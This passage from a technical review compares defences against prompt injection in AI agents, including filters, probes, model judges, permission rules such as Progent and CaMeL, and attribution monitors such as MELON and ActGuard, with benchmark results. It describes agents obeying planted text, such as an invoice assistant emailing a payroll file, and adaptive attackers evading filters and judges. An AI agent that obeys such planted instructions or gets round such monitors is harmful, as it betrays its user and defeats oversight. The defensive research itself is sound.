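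On Markdown pages, the filter flagged 7.4% of clean pages and caught about 94% of attacked ones. At a stricter threshold, it flagged 0.9% of clean pages and caught about 84% of attacked ones. Both detection rates are calculated from the accuracy scores that Chen and colleagues report. If one page in 1,000 carried an injection, about 1% of the filter's alarms would be correct at the looser threshold and about 9% at the stricter one.

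Large prompted models did worse on these pages. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged 15.1% of the clean Markdown pages and GPT-5.5 flagged 21.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 3.8%, but it missed more attacks. These rates are far above the 0.56% that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4.1, an older model. The prompts differed, but the difference in benign content probably explains much of the gap. Real web pages are full of buttons, help text and other legitimate instructions, while AgentDojo's tool results are simpler.

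The miss rates may understate how often filters miss attacks in general. Chen and colleagues found candidate pages with an existing injection classifier and a list of text patterns, then kept those that language models judged to be attacks. The benchmark therefore excludes any injection that none of these methods recognised.

Another experiment tested the filter against an attacker who revises failed injections. The agent ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the attacker had up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks. The first attempt used the original injection. After a failure, language models examined the agent's run and revised the injection. When the filter flagged a page, the agent received a notice instead of the page.

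| Result | No filter | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeds | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% |
| Success within 64 attempts, attacks that must change data | 82.13% | 66.67% |
| User tasks completed on clean pages | 97.85% | 91.21% |

The filter blocked 968 of the 1,024 original injected pages (94.53%), which nobody had revised to get past it. Attackers who could try up to 64 versions of a page still succeeded on 84.18% of tasks, counting a task as lost if any version worked. Of the 862 successful attacks, 848 worked on a version that the filter had let through. The other 14 succeeded even though the filter blocked the page, in some cases because the attacker only wanted to disrupt the task.

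If attempts were independent, a 2.8% chance of success on each would give an attacker an 84% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. They aren't independent, since the attacker learns from failures and some tasks stay hard, but the calculation shows how a filter can stop nearly every malicious page and still fail to protect most tasks.

The block rate also overstates how much harm the filter prevented. Without the filter, the original injections succeeded on only 41 of the 1,024 tasks, because the agent ignored the rest. The filter blocked 968 pages but reduced the number of successful attacks by only 27, to 14.

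The filter slowed the attacker down, raising the average number of attempts needed from 9.7 to 17.0 (counting failures as 64 attempts). It also flagged 6.9% of the clean pages in this test, and the share of user tasks the agent completed fell by 6.6 percentage points.

### A classifier, an activation-based detector and a model judge

In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) compared three kinds of detector against the same human attackers. They organised a public contest in which 839 people tried to make a simulated email assistant send an unauthorised message. Participants knew which defences were active and got feedback on each attempt, but didn't see the assistant's answers or the exact name of the email tool. They made 461,640 submissions in two phases, and the organisers strengthened the defences before the second.

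The text classifier was Microsoft's Prompt Shield. The activation-based detector, TaskTracker, records the numbers inside a language model before and after the model reads the email, then uses a simple classifier to look for a change that suggests the model has taken on a new task. The judge was a language model prompted to flag injections. After the contest, the researchers ran all the detectors on the submissions that had made the assistant call the email tool.

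| Detector | Attacks caught, phase 1 | Attacks caught, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

At these settings, none of the detectors raised a false alarm on the researchers' benign emails, which were synthetic and may have been tidier than real ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the classifier performed poorly because ordinary work emails contain instructions and many of the successful attacks read like ordinary work emails.

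As in the browser experiment, persistent attackers could get past a filter that caught nearly every attempt. The judge had a detection rate of 99.4%, and the teams that beat it in phase 1 needed an average of 506 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for the classifier, although the numbers varied widely between teams. In one scenario, the assistant was GPT-4o-mini and the attacker also had to extract a profit forecast from another email. There, 32% of the teams that tried to beat the judge eventually did, compared with 60% for the classifier and 17% for all the defences together.

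However, only 4% of the submissions that escaped detection had made the assistant call the email tool, compared with about 19% of those that a detector caught. Text that a detector classifies as harmless is apparently also less likely to influence the agent. Fewer than 1% of phase 1 submissions got through every stage, from retrieval to a tool call with the right contents.

In phase 1 of the contest, the original classifier missed 39.6% of attacks and TaskTracker with Phi-4 missed 11.9%. If those misses were independent, 4.7% of attacks would have escaped both. The actual share was 7.6%, so the two detectors tended to miss the same attacks, but together they still caught considerably more than either did alone. In phase 2, nobody beat the full set of defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed several defences at once, so the result doesn't show which change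 mattered.

### Probes that learned the conversation

TaskTracker is one of the detectors that examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text. The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the agent model's activations just before the agent acts. This adds almost no computation because the model has already produced the activations. Anthropic runs probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

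Kale and Vishwanath found that the usual test for such probes is badly flawed. Researchers take attacked runs from AgentDojo and train the probe to distinguish the moments just after the agent reads an injection from all other moments in those runs. But injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable points and usually make the tool output longer. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of its texts. It used neither the model nor the content of the messages, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, close to the real probes' 0.97 to 1.00.

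They then tried fairer comparisons on six open models. They compared each attack with the same moment from a clean run of the same task, and with a version containing a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. At the default threshold, in applications the probes had seen in training, standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean moments and 98% of the harmless notices. So a probe with a nearly perfect test score would have raised an alarm on most ordinary traffic of this kind.

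Adding such harmless cases to the training data largely fixed this. The median false-alarm rates fell to 17% and 11%, and the probe still flagged nearly all attacks written as plain text. However, it also flagged 33% of harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. With a threshold that flags 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications, the retrained probe caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications it had never seen, it caught 82%.

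Kale and Vishwanath built all their test cases from a single AgentDojo template and didn't study attackers who adapt to the probe. Their criticism applies less to TaskTracker, which holds the rest of the conversation fixed by comparing the model's state before and after it reads the same email. But it applies to any detector whose benign examples differ from its attacks in some easily detected way besides the injection. Chen and colleagues paired their pages to avoid such differences, and clean twins also improved a text-only filter.

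### How well the models resist without a filter

A filter adds less protection if the agent's own model ignores planted text, and newer models ignore most fixed attacks. When Chen and colleagues ran their 1,024 tasks against seven models with no filter, the original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks. After up to 64 attempts, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% against the other five, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.

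Attacks that had to change something, such as by sending a message or altering a file, were harder than those that only had to distort the answer. These harder attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 29% against GPT-5.5, but at least 59% of the time against each of the other models. The strongest models therefore offer real protection against the actions that matter most to an agent's owner, but not enough to rely on against a persistent attacker. Chen and colleagues did not run this adaptive test on two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

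The contest emails produced similar results against somewhat older models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them unchanged, and 47% succeeded against GPT-5 mini and 23% against GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. On other agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks had succeeded against GPT-5. The researchers also had a model write 500 new attacks based on the contest's most successful patterns, without feedback from the target models. Of these, 18% succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

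### Why operators still use filters

A model that can recognise an injection may still obey it. Chen and colleagues showed 15 models the same pages containing injections twice, once asking them to detect injections and once as part of a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the detection test. They counted any movement towards the planted instruction as following it, and their prompt told the agents to finish everything without asking for confirmation. Even so, a second reading by a model that only checks the text can catch attacks that the agent would act on.

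That second reading can be fast and cheap. BrowseSafe-Guard takes about 80 milliseconds to read a page in Markdown and costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the large models in the comparison cost $19 to $181. A filter also acts before the planted text reaches the agent, so it can prevent harms that a check on tool calls would miss, such as a false statement in the final answer. Many attackers also don't revise their text to get past a filter. Someone who plants one fixed message on thousands of web pages, and never learns which agents read it, faces the filter's 95% block rate. Nasr and colleagues broke every filter they tried, but they still recommend filters as a limited part of a larger defence because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

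If a filter blocks every page it flags, a false-positive rate of a few per cent makes a noticeable share of ordinary tasks fail. Kale and Vishwanath describe a filter that instead sends flagged text to a slower, more accurate model. If it flagged 1% of benign tool results, it would send about 10,000 of every million to the second model, and the agent would read the rest without delay.

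## Experiments on rules and model judges that check each tool call

A runtime monitor can use a rule or a model judge to check a proposed tool call before it runs. A rule compares the tool, its arguments and the destination with a written policy. A model judge is a second language model that checks whether the proposed call fits the user's request. A rule gives the same result however the attacker words the planted text, but it covers only the cases its author foresaw. A judge can handle unforeseen requests, but it makes mistakes, and an attacker may be able to influence it.

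### The payroll email and a legitimate one

In the poisoned run, the invoice assistant proposes `send_email` with an outside address and a payroll file. A policy for this request might allow only `search_email` and `read_email`, so the program that runs the tools would refuse the call. The blanket rule against mail to outside addresses would also block it. A judge would receive the call along with the request for a summary, and should conclude that emailing a payroll file doesn't help produce one.

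The next day, the user asks the assistant to forward an invoice to the company's accountant, who works at another firm. The blanket rule blocks this `send_email` call too, which is a false alarm. A judge that reads the user's request can allow the call, and so can a narrower rule that permits email only to the accountant's address and with no attachment other than that invoice.

But the finer rule has to be written after the user makes the request, and the address has to come from a source that attackers can't edit, such as the company's address book. If the address comes from an email that only appears to be from the accountant, both the rule and the judge may approve a message to the attacker.

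In their network-management tests, Shayoni and colleagues compared a judge with a rule finer than the ban on all configuration changes described earlier. The judge was the same model that had proposed the tool call, prompted a second time with the task and the proposed call but not the ticket or log that contained the injection. It reduced unsafe actions from 82.5% to 10% of 240 attack cases. The rate with the judge differed widely between models, at 29% for Qwen2.5-7B and zero for Llama3.1-8B.

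The finer rule allowed a configuration change only if a trusted record showed approval for that tool, device and change during the current maintenance window. It let no unsafe action through in the 240 attacks, and it passed all 30 approved changes. The rule's success against the attacks follows largely from the design, because no attack came with a genuine approval record and the researchers assumed that attackers can't forge one. Still, many companies already keep such records for risky changes. The researchers didn't run the judge on the approved changes, so its false-alarm rate on them is unknown.

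### StepShield and the timing of alarms

Felicia and colleagues compared rules with a judge on a wider range of harmful actions. Their benchmark, StepShield, contains runs by coding agents, and they don't present any of the violations as the result of an injection. A run counts as harmful if the agent departs from its assigned task in a way that causes or risks harm. The six types of violation are stealing data, gaining unauthorised permissions, misusing computing resources, slipping malicious code into software that others install, destroying data, and leaving hidden access for later. Language models wrote the runs from 127 incident patterns, and security engineers reviewed them. The results therefore show how well a monitor recognises harmful actions, but not whether it would still recognise them if an attacker tried to make them look normal.

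The main test used 108 harmful runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. Each monitor received one proposed action at a time, before the action ran.

| Monitor | Harmful runs caught | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 |
| 847 pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 |
| Constraints in 23 categories | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 |

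The pattern rules search for suspicious strings in code and commands. They flagged clean runs almost as often as harmful ones, so their alarms are hardly any evidence of harm. The judge's alarms are much stronger evidence, because it flagged harmful runs about 17 times as often as clean ones.

The early intervention rate measures whether an alarm comes at a useful moment. If s_r is the first harmful step in a run and s_d is the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm, then

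early intervention rate = (runs with s_r ≤ s_d ≤ s_r + 3) / (harmful runs with an alarm)

An alarm before the first harmful step gets no credit because the agent has done nothing wrong yet. On average, the pattern rules raised their first alarm five steps before the harm began. Their rate of 0.23 is about what an alarm at a random step would get (0.24). Multiplying each method's rate by the share of harmful runs it caught gives the share of all harmful runs with a timely alarm, 85% for the judge and 20% for the pattern rules.

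The measure is too lenient for actions that can't be undone. If the payroll search at step 6 counts as the first harmful step, an alarm at step 9 still counts as early, even though the email has already been sent. The judge usually did better than the measure requires. Among its alarms that came at or after the first harmful step, the typical one came at that step. It was weaker on the violations most like the payroll email, with a rate of 0.78 for data theft, though that figure comes from only about 18 runs.

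Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors as a class are unsuited to watching agents in real time. Their evidence supports this only for fixed lists of suspicious strings applied to every task, not for rules written for a particular request, such as one that lets the agent send mail only to the accountant.

Accuracy and cost also depend on which model is the judge. In the same benchmark, o4-mini flagged only 0.9% of clean runs but caught 88% of harmful ones. Claude Opus 4 caught 93%, slightly fewer than GPT-4.1-mini, and cost 50 times as much.

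### What a judge is allowed to read

Two earlier judges were designed specifically to counter prompt injection. *The Task Shield* (2024) describes a judge that extracts instructions from an agent's run and checks whether each one contributes to the user's goals. Its developers tested it on AgentDojo with one family of models and acknowledge that adaptive attacks could beat it. AlignmentCheck, part of an open-source package of safeguards described in *LlamaFirewall* (2025), compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's objective. Its developers say it needs a large, capable model to work well.

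They also warn that an attacker can aim an injection at the judge. To reduce this risk, AlignmentCheck doesn't receive tool outputs directly, and an input filter scans what it does receive. Shayoni and colleagues withheld the poisoned ticket from their judge for a similar reason. The precaution is sensible, because the judge in the email contest read the attackers' messages and some teams eventually beat it.

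Withholding the text also removes evidence. In the refund attack, a judge without the tool results would have had neither the false claim that led to the third refund nor the records to check it against. Even with the text withheld, planted content can reach the judge through the agent's reasoning, because an agent that acts on a false claim will repeat it as its reason.

### Reviewing single actions in long runs

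In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu and colleagues tested reviewers on staged attacks, such as the refund attack. In a staged attack, the injection influences at least two connected steps of a run, and the agent still produces the kind of result the user asked for. The researchers collected normal runs of Claude Code and Codex in eight kinds of work, including order handling, email and code review, and paired each with an attacked run of the same task. Most of the 479 attacks involved three or more steps. The researchers kept only attacks that had succeeded against the agent, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often staged attacks work.

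Each reviewer had to pass or block 3,112 actions. The researchers had used evidence hidden from the reviewers, such as what happened after an action, to help them judge that 1,140 of the actions carried out or advanced an attack.

The researchers tested four reviewers. VIGIL compares an action with the user's stated intent. ARGUS requires support for the action from trusted sources. AgentDoG is a small model trained to recognise risky actions in context. The fourth, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), is the researchers' own method. In PAA, a language model splits the action into parts, such as the recipient and the attachment, and quotes the text that supplied each part and the text that led the agent to choose it. Ordinary code then confirms that the quoted passages exist. PAA blocks the action if text that an attacker could have written meets two conditions. The text must have had a material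 effect on the action that the user's task doesn't justify, and it must either have steered the agent without authority or conflict with other evidence.

| Reviewer and its model | Missed, Claude Code runs | False blocks, Claude Code runs | Missed, Codex runs | False blocks, Codex runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA, Claude Sonnet 5 | 13.9% | 6.0% | 14.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA, GPT-5.5 | 11.1% | 21.9% | 32.1% | 14.0% |
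| ARGUS, Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9% | 32.5% | 52.7% | 15.8% |
| ARGUS, GPT-5.5 | 47.4% | 43.3% | 45.0% | 30.6% |
| VIGIL, Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.6% | 14.1% | 69.3% | 22.6% |
| VIGIL, GPT-5.5 | 80.4% | 14.4% | 84.9% | 11.8% |
| AgentDoG, own model | 59.9% | 40.9% | 68.1% | 27.2% |

The table is somewhat unfair to ARGUS and VIGIL because it counts every harmful final message as a miss, and they can't review final messages. On the tool calls that both ARGUS and PAA could review, ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 missed 22% to 25% of the harmful calls, but it blocked 48% of the harmless calls in the Claude Code runs and 20% in the Codex runs. PAA missed about 13% of the harmful calls and blocked about 7% of the harmless ones. With GPT-5.5 on the Codex runs, ARGUS missed fewer harmful calls than PAA (10% against 23%) but blocked far more harmless ones.

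Even PAA's best false-block rate is high for everyday use. If one action in 1,000 advanced an attack, only about 1% of PAA's blocks would be correct. PAA with Sonnet 5 would have interrupted 5% to 7% of benign runs that changed something or sent something out along the way. It would also have withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all benign runs, compared with 21% to 38% for PAA with GPT-5.5.

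Some of these false blocks are defensible. In one group of Codex runs, the user had forbidden the agent to create files, but the agent's packaged instructions required it to create one. The file had nothing to do with the attack, so blocking it counts as an error under the labels. Without that group, the false-block rate with Sonnet 5 on the Codex runs falls from 7.7% to 5.6%.

A simpler rule would block any action influenced by text that an attacker could have written. Liu and colleagues calculated that this would stop between 84% and 100% of the harmless actions, because agents do most of their normal work with such text.

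Liu and colleagues designed both PAA and the benchmark, and they didn't test the same model as a plain judge that decides in a single pass. The results therefore don't show how much of PAA's advantage comes from its elaborate procedure. The attackers could study similar runs in advance, but they couldn't change an attack during a run, and no attack targeted the reviewer. PAA reads text that attackers write, so they could revise that text to try to get past it, and the 14% miss rate doesn't measure how often they would succeed. The researchers also scored recorded runs instead of stopping live ones, so they didn't measure whether agents recovered after a block and finished the task.

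### Progent's permission rules

In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) try to get the precision of finer rules without asking a person to write them for every request. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. For the accountant's invoice, a rule could allow `send_email` only when the recipient is the accountant's address. Progent checks "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it normally returns an error message so that the agent can continue with the user's task.

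A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside content. That policy may turn out to be too narrow. If the user says "our accountant" and the agent has to look up the address, the first policy can't contain it. So after a tool result, the model may propose a new policy. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies the new policy P′ automatically only when

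A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked. Any other change needs approval from a person or a preset rule. If message 3 fools the model into proposing a rule that allows email to the attacker, the solver detects the added permission and the approver can refuse it.

This check guarantees only that permissions don't grow without approval. If the first policy already allows email to any address because the user never named the accountant's, the agent can email the attacker without a new permission. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task needs, or one that only changes the agent's written answer. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies, and that hostile tool results could loosen those policies through updates.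 The solver prevents this loosening only if the approver refuses bad updates.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o both running the agent and writing the policies, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. In this test, the researchers automatically approved every policy update to simulate a careless user. The first policy without any updates reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates asked for new permissions, so review would not take much of the user's time on tasks like these.

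On Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and policies written by hand stopped these attacks too.

### An adaptive test of Progent

The researchers also tried three attacks aimed at the model that updates the policy, and attack success rose only slightly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (June 2026) repeated this kind of test in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, using a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, both as the agent and to write the policies. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings and ran the experiment three times.

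| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean attack success | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, even though it was designed with the defence in mind. Narisetty and colleagues warn that it may have been weak. Trying to influence the policy model probably made the text less persuasive to the agent. The attacker knew how Progent worked but used a single handwritten template, unlike the automated search that beat the input filters. Narisetty and colleagues didn't try an optimised attack, or one that stays within the calls Progent already allows. The office setting adds no evidence because the agent ignored every injection there even without a defence. The result is encouraging but doesn't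 show that Progent would withstand a persistent attacker.

Progent reduced task completion much more than in the original experiment. Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of user tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it, a loss of about two in five of the tasks it could otherwise finish. In the Slack setting, the share fell from 47.5% to 20.8%, while in banking it didn't change. Progent also required about 15 times as many calls to the language model per task. A small model probably writes worse policies than GPT-4o, which could explain why Shi, He and colleagues saw almost no loss. An operator who uses a cheap model to save money on writing policies might therefore find that the agent completes fewer tasks.

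### Whether only fixed rules give assurance

Narisetty and colleagues argue that security against injection has to come from fixed checks outside the model. They compare injection with an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed commands into fields meant for data. Developers solved that problem by fixing the structure of each database query before adding the user's data, and not by getting better at recognising malicious input. A language model has no such boundary between instructions and data, so on this view the boundary has to be built around it. A judge doesn't provide one because it is also a language model and an attacker can inject instructions into it too. (The researchers work for a company that builds security tools on this principle.)

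CaMeL is the clearest example of the approach. One model turns the user's trusted request into a Python program that fixes which tools to call and in what order (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). A second model, with no access to tools, extracts information from the untrusted content. While the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from and checks a policy before every tool call (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). If the user asks for a summary of invoices, the program has no `send_email` step, and nothing in message 3 can add one. If the user asks to forward an invoice, the step exists, but a policy can block the call if the recipient came from a stranger's message.

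According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers reported that it solved 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). A loss of seven percentage points is modest for that level of protection, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the gap will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

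CaMeL's developers showed that information can still leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stops with an error. CaMeL also isn't designed to prevent false statements in the agent's answer.

The objection to fixed rules is that many useful tasks can't be planned before the agent reads untrusted text. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to read an email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. A rule that allows only new calendar entries can handle that case. But if the user says "do whatever Alice's email asks", the permitted actions depend on the email itself. The system then has to refuse, ask the user, or allow actions based on untrusted text. Asking the user brings back the approval fatigue described earlier and lets the attacker try to deceive the user. Narisetty and colleagues call this the deepest open problem for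 their approach.

AgentDojo contains relatively few such tasks, so the 77% may overstate how much work an agent could finish under CaMeL in practice. *AgentDyn* (2026) tests CaMeL, Progent and other defences on open-ended tasks, some of which include helpful instructions from third parties. Narisetty and colleagues cite it as evidence that policies for realistic tasks are hard to get right and often too strict. *AgentDyn* also reports that agents often stopped to ask for confirmation at unplanned steps, such as requesting a one-time code by email, and so completed far fewer tasks.

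The two sides agree more than they appear to. Liu and colleagues, whose reviewer relies on a model's judgement, describe it as an addition to permission rules, not a replacement for them. For the invoice assistant, a rule that allows only reading takes little compute and stops the payroll email completely. For an agent that handles refunds, a rule could require a payment record showing that an earlier refund had bounced, similar to the approval record that Shayoni and colleagues required. Where no such record exists and the task is open-ended, a judge may be the only automatic check that lets the agent finish its work.

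Attacks that use only permitted calls are the hardest case for both rules and model judges, and the least tested. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test them next. Many of the staged attacks come close because they work through tools the agent legitimately needs, but Liu and colleagues tested neither Progent nor CaMeL on those attacks.

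## Experiments that trace a tool call to the content behind it

Rules and judges decide whether a proposed call is acceptable, while another group of defences looks for what caused it. In the invoice example, a request for a summary gives the assistant no reason to email a payroll file, so something it read must have led to the call. A monitor that can trace the call to message 3 rather than the user's request provides evidence of an injection, even when the call looks ordinary. The reviewer PAA, described above, does part of this by having a model quote the text behind each part of an action.

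Researchers trace a tool call to the content that caused it in three ways. They can rerun the agent with the request or the content changed and see whether the call recurs. They can score passages by how much each contributed to the call. Or they can work back through the logs after someone notices a suspicious call. Rerunning and scoring can happen before the call runs.

### MELON's second run

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, rerun the agent without the user's request. They reason that once planted text has taken over an agent, its next call hardly depends on what the user asked:

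P(next call | request, earlier steps, tool results) ≈ P(next call | tool results)

In a normal run the request matters, so removing it should change the call. MELON checks this at every step:

1. The agent proposes its next call as usual.
2. MELON prepares a second input. It replaces the user's request with a neutral one that normally needs no tools, drops the agent's earlier steps and joins all the tool results into one text.
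3. The same model responds to this second input. If the tool results contain no instructions, it should call no tool. If they contain planted instructions, it will often propose the attacker's call.
4. MELON stores the calls from the second run for later steps too, because the real agent may do some of the user's work before it turns to the attacker's.
5. MELON converts each call into a vector of numbers and compares the agent's real calls with the stored ones. If any pair is similar enough, it raises an alarm.

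A tool call in the second run isn't enough to raise an alarm. Planted text often fails to divert an agent that is working on a user's task, and stopping the agent in those cases would lose work without preventing harm.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo with three models and four kinds of attack. When combined with a defence that adds text to the prompt, MELON cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 0.32%, and the agent completed 68.72% of user tasks.

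In *AgentSentry*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) later ran MELON on AgentDojo to compare it with their own method. Used on its own, MELON kept average attack success below 2% with all three models they tested, but it flagged between 14% and 24% of clean runs. Under attack, the GPT-4o agent finished 30% of user tasks with MELON and 50% with no defence. The researchers had a reason to show a rival's weaknesses, but the loss is plausible because MELON stops the run when it raises an alarm. MELON also needs an extra model call at every step.

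Adaptive attacks succeed far more often than the attacks in these tests. Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on an agent running Llama-3.3-70B, with a large computing budget. Their attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with it. MELON's comparison works only if the planted text has the same effect in both runs. If the text acts only in the real run, the second run produces no matching call, and MELON treats the real call as the user's. The 76% is perhaps more worrying, because those attackers didn't need to know about the second run.

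### ActGuard's search for the responsible passage

A match between two runs shows that retrieved text probably caused a call, but not which passage. A monitor that can find the passage can remove it and let the agent carry on. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) built such a defence in *ActGuard*.

Each time the agent proposes a call, it also names one to three tools that it will probably need next. ActGuard uses this list to decide how to examine the next call, but doesn't forbid tools that are missing from it. A ban would be unworkable because, on clean runs, the lists matched the agent's next step only 59% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. Plans for the whole run matched much less often, at 10% to 16%.

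In the poisoned invoice run, the assistant might read message 3 and expect to use `read_email` or `search_email` next. Instead it proposes `search_files` with the query "payroll". Since that tool isn't on the list, ActGuard looks for text that could explain the change. It splits the earlier tool results into short passages, picks the five most closely related to the call, and hides each in turn. For each passage s it calculates

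Δ(s) = m(all tool results) − m(all tool results except s)

where m is the log-probability of the proposed tool minus that of the likeliest expected tool, each divided by the length of the tool's name in tokens. Hiding the passage about payroll should make `search_files` less likely relative to `read_email`, so Δ is positive.

ActGuard sends every passage with a positive score, along with its neighbours, to a second model called the verifier. The verifier also receives the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results. It should conclude that a summary of invoices doesn't require payroll files. ActGuard then replaces the planted passage with a short notice and has the assistant choose again, so the payroll search never runs. The rest of message 3 is still there, so the assistant can include that invoice in its summary.

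A call to an expected tool can still contain a harmful argument. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to forward an invoice to the accountant, and message 3 contained an instruction to use a different address. `send_email` would be on the list, so ActGuard would search the tool results for the source of the address. When Wang and colleagues switched off this second check, attack success rose from 3.0% to 24.5% in one part of the benchmark.

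They tested ActGuard on AgentDyn. Each cell gives the result without ActGuard, then with it.

| Agent's model | Attack success | Clean tasks completed | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1% → 2.1% | 46.7% → 48.3% | 35.4% → 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.1% → 2.3% | 5.0% → 26.7% | 7.7% → 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5.4% → 0.0% | 70.0% → 60.0% | 67.7% → 57.5% |

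On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, ActGuard reduced attack success from 33.9% to 0.4% without reducing the number of clean tasks completed.

Gemini's gain on clean tasks probably comes from ActGuard's detailed prompt, since those runs contained no attacks to stop. The prompt includes an instruction to keep using tools until the task is done, which probably helps a model that otherwise stops too early. It may also mask some of the defence's negative effect on GPT-4o-mini's task completion. DeepSeek already resisted most attacks without ActGuard. Adding it prevented the remaining 5% but lowered task completion by ten percentage points.

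Wang and colleagues don't report how many clean runs ActGuard disturbs, but they do report that 87.5% of the passages its verifier marked as malicious were malicious. This precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer than in AgentDyn, which has 560 attacked cases and only 60 clean tasks. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-5-mini as the verifier, precision fell to 69% and the agent completed half as many user tasks under attack.

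ActGuard roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds, and raised token costs by about a quarter. Much of the delay comes from calculating Δ, which ActGuard does with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The score therefore measures a passage's influence on that model, which may differ from its influence on the agent.

The researchers also tried two attacks designed for ActGuard, one aimed at its five-passage limit and one at its verifier. Neither raised attack success, although heavy use of the first left some user tasks unfinished. Both attacks used fixed text, and nobody has reported an attack on ActGuard that learns from failed attempts, so its 2% attack success rate isn't comparable with the 76% and 95% for MELON.

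The best argument for this approach is that it lets the agent change its plan. In the same AgentDyn tests with GPT-4o-mini, agents restricted by Progent's permission rules completed 4% of user tasks under attack, and agents using CaMeL completed none. CaMeL also scored zero on clean tasks with every model, which may mean it was badly matched to the test setup.

### AgentSentry's test over several turns

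An agent may read planted instructions in a calendar entry, do two useful things for the user, and only then follow them. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSentry, first released in February 2026, for such delayed attacks.

AgentSentry pauses whenever a tool has returned a result and the agent is about to act. It then has the model propose a next step under up to four conditions, without running any of the proposed calls.

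| Input | Tool results as received | Tool results with suspect instructions removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | The pending call | Does the pending call survive? |
| Audit prompt | Does the content push the agent towards a call? | Does that call disappear? |

The audit prompt tells the model to report, word for word, any text that tries to direct the agent. Ordinary code then deletes the reported text. AgentSentry raises an immediate alarm if both the pending call and the call that the audit exposed disappear after the deletion. Unlike MELON, AgentSentry keeps the user's request in place for the main comparison and changes only the content.

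In one AgentDojo run, the user wanted to arrange a lunch, and a calendar entry contained planted text about the user's email. The agent's first two calls looked up a contact and created the event. The agent still proposed both calls when AgentSentry removed the planted instructions, so AgentSentry let them run even though the audit had already exposed the planted text. The third call would have opened the user's unread mail. The agent didn't propose it without the instructions, so AgentSentry withheld the call, and the agent finished arranging the lunch.

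For slower attacks, AgentSentry also tracks two values over the last three decision points. U is 1 if the pending call disappears when the audit prompt replaces the user's request. M is 1 if the call exposed by the audit disappears after the deletion. AgentSentry fits a straight line to each series and calculates

risk = ½ [max(0, −slope of U) + max(0, slope of M)]

A falling U suggests that the user's request is losing influence, and a rising M suggests that the content is gaining influence. AgentSentry raises an alarm if the risk is at least 0.25 and M was positive at one of the three points. It also raises an alarm if the agent later proposes a consequential call that an earlier audit had exposed.

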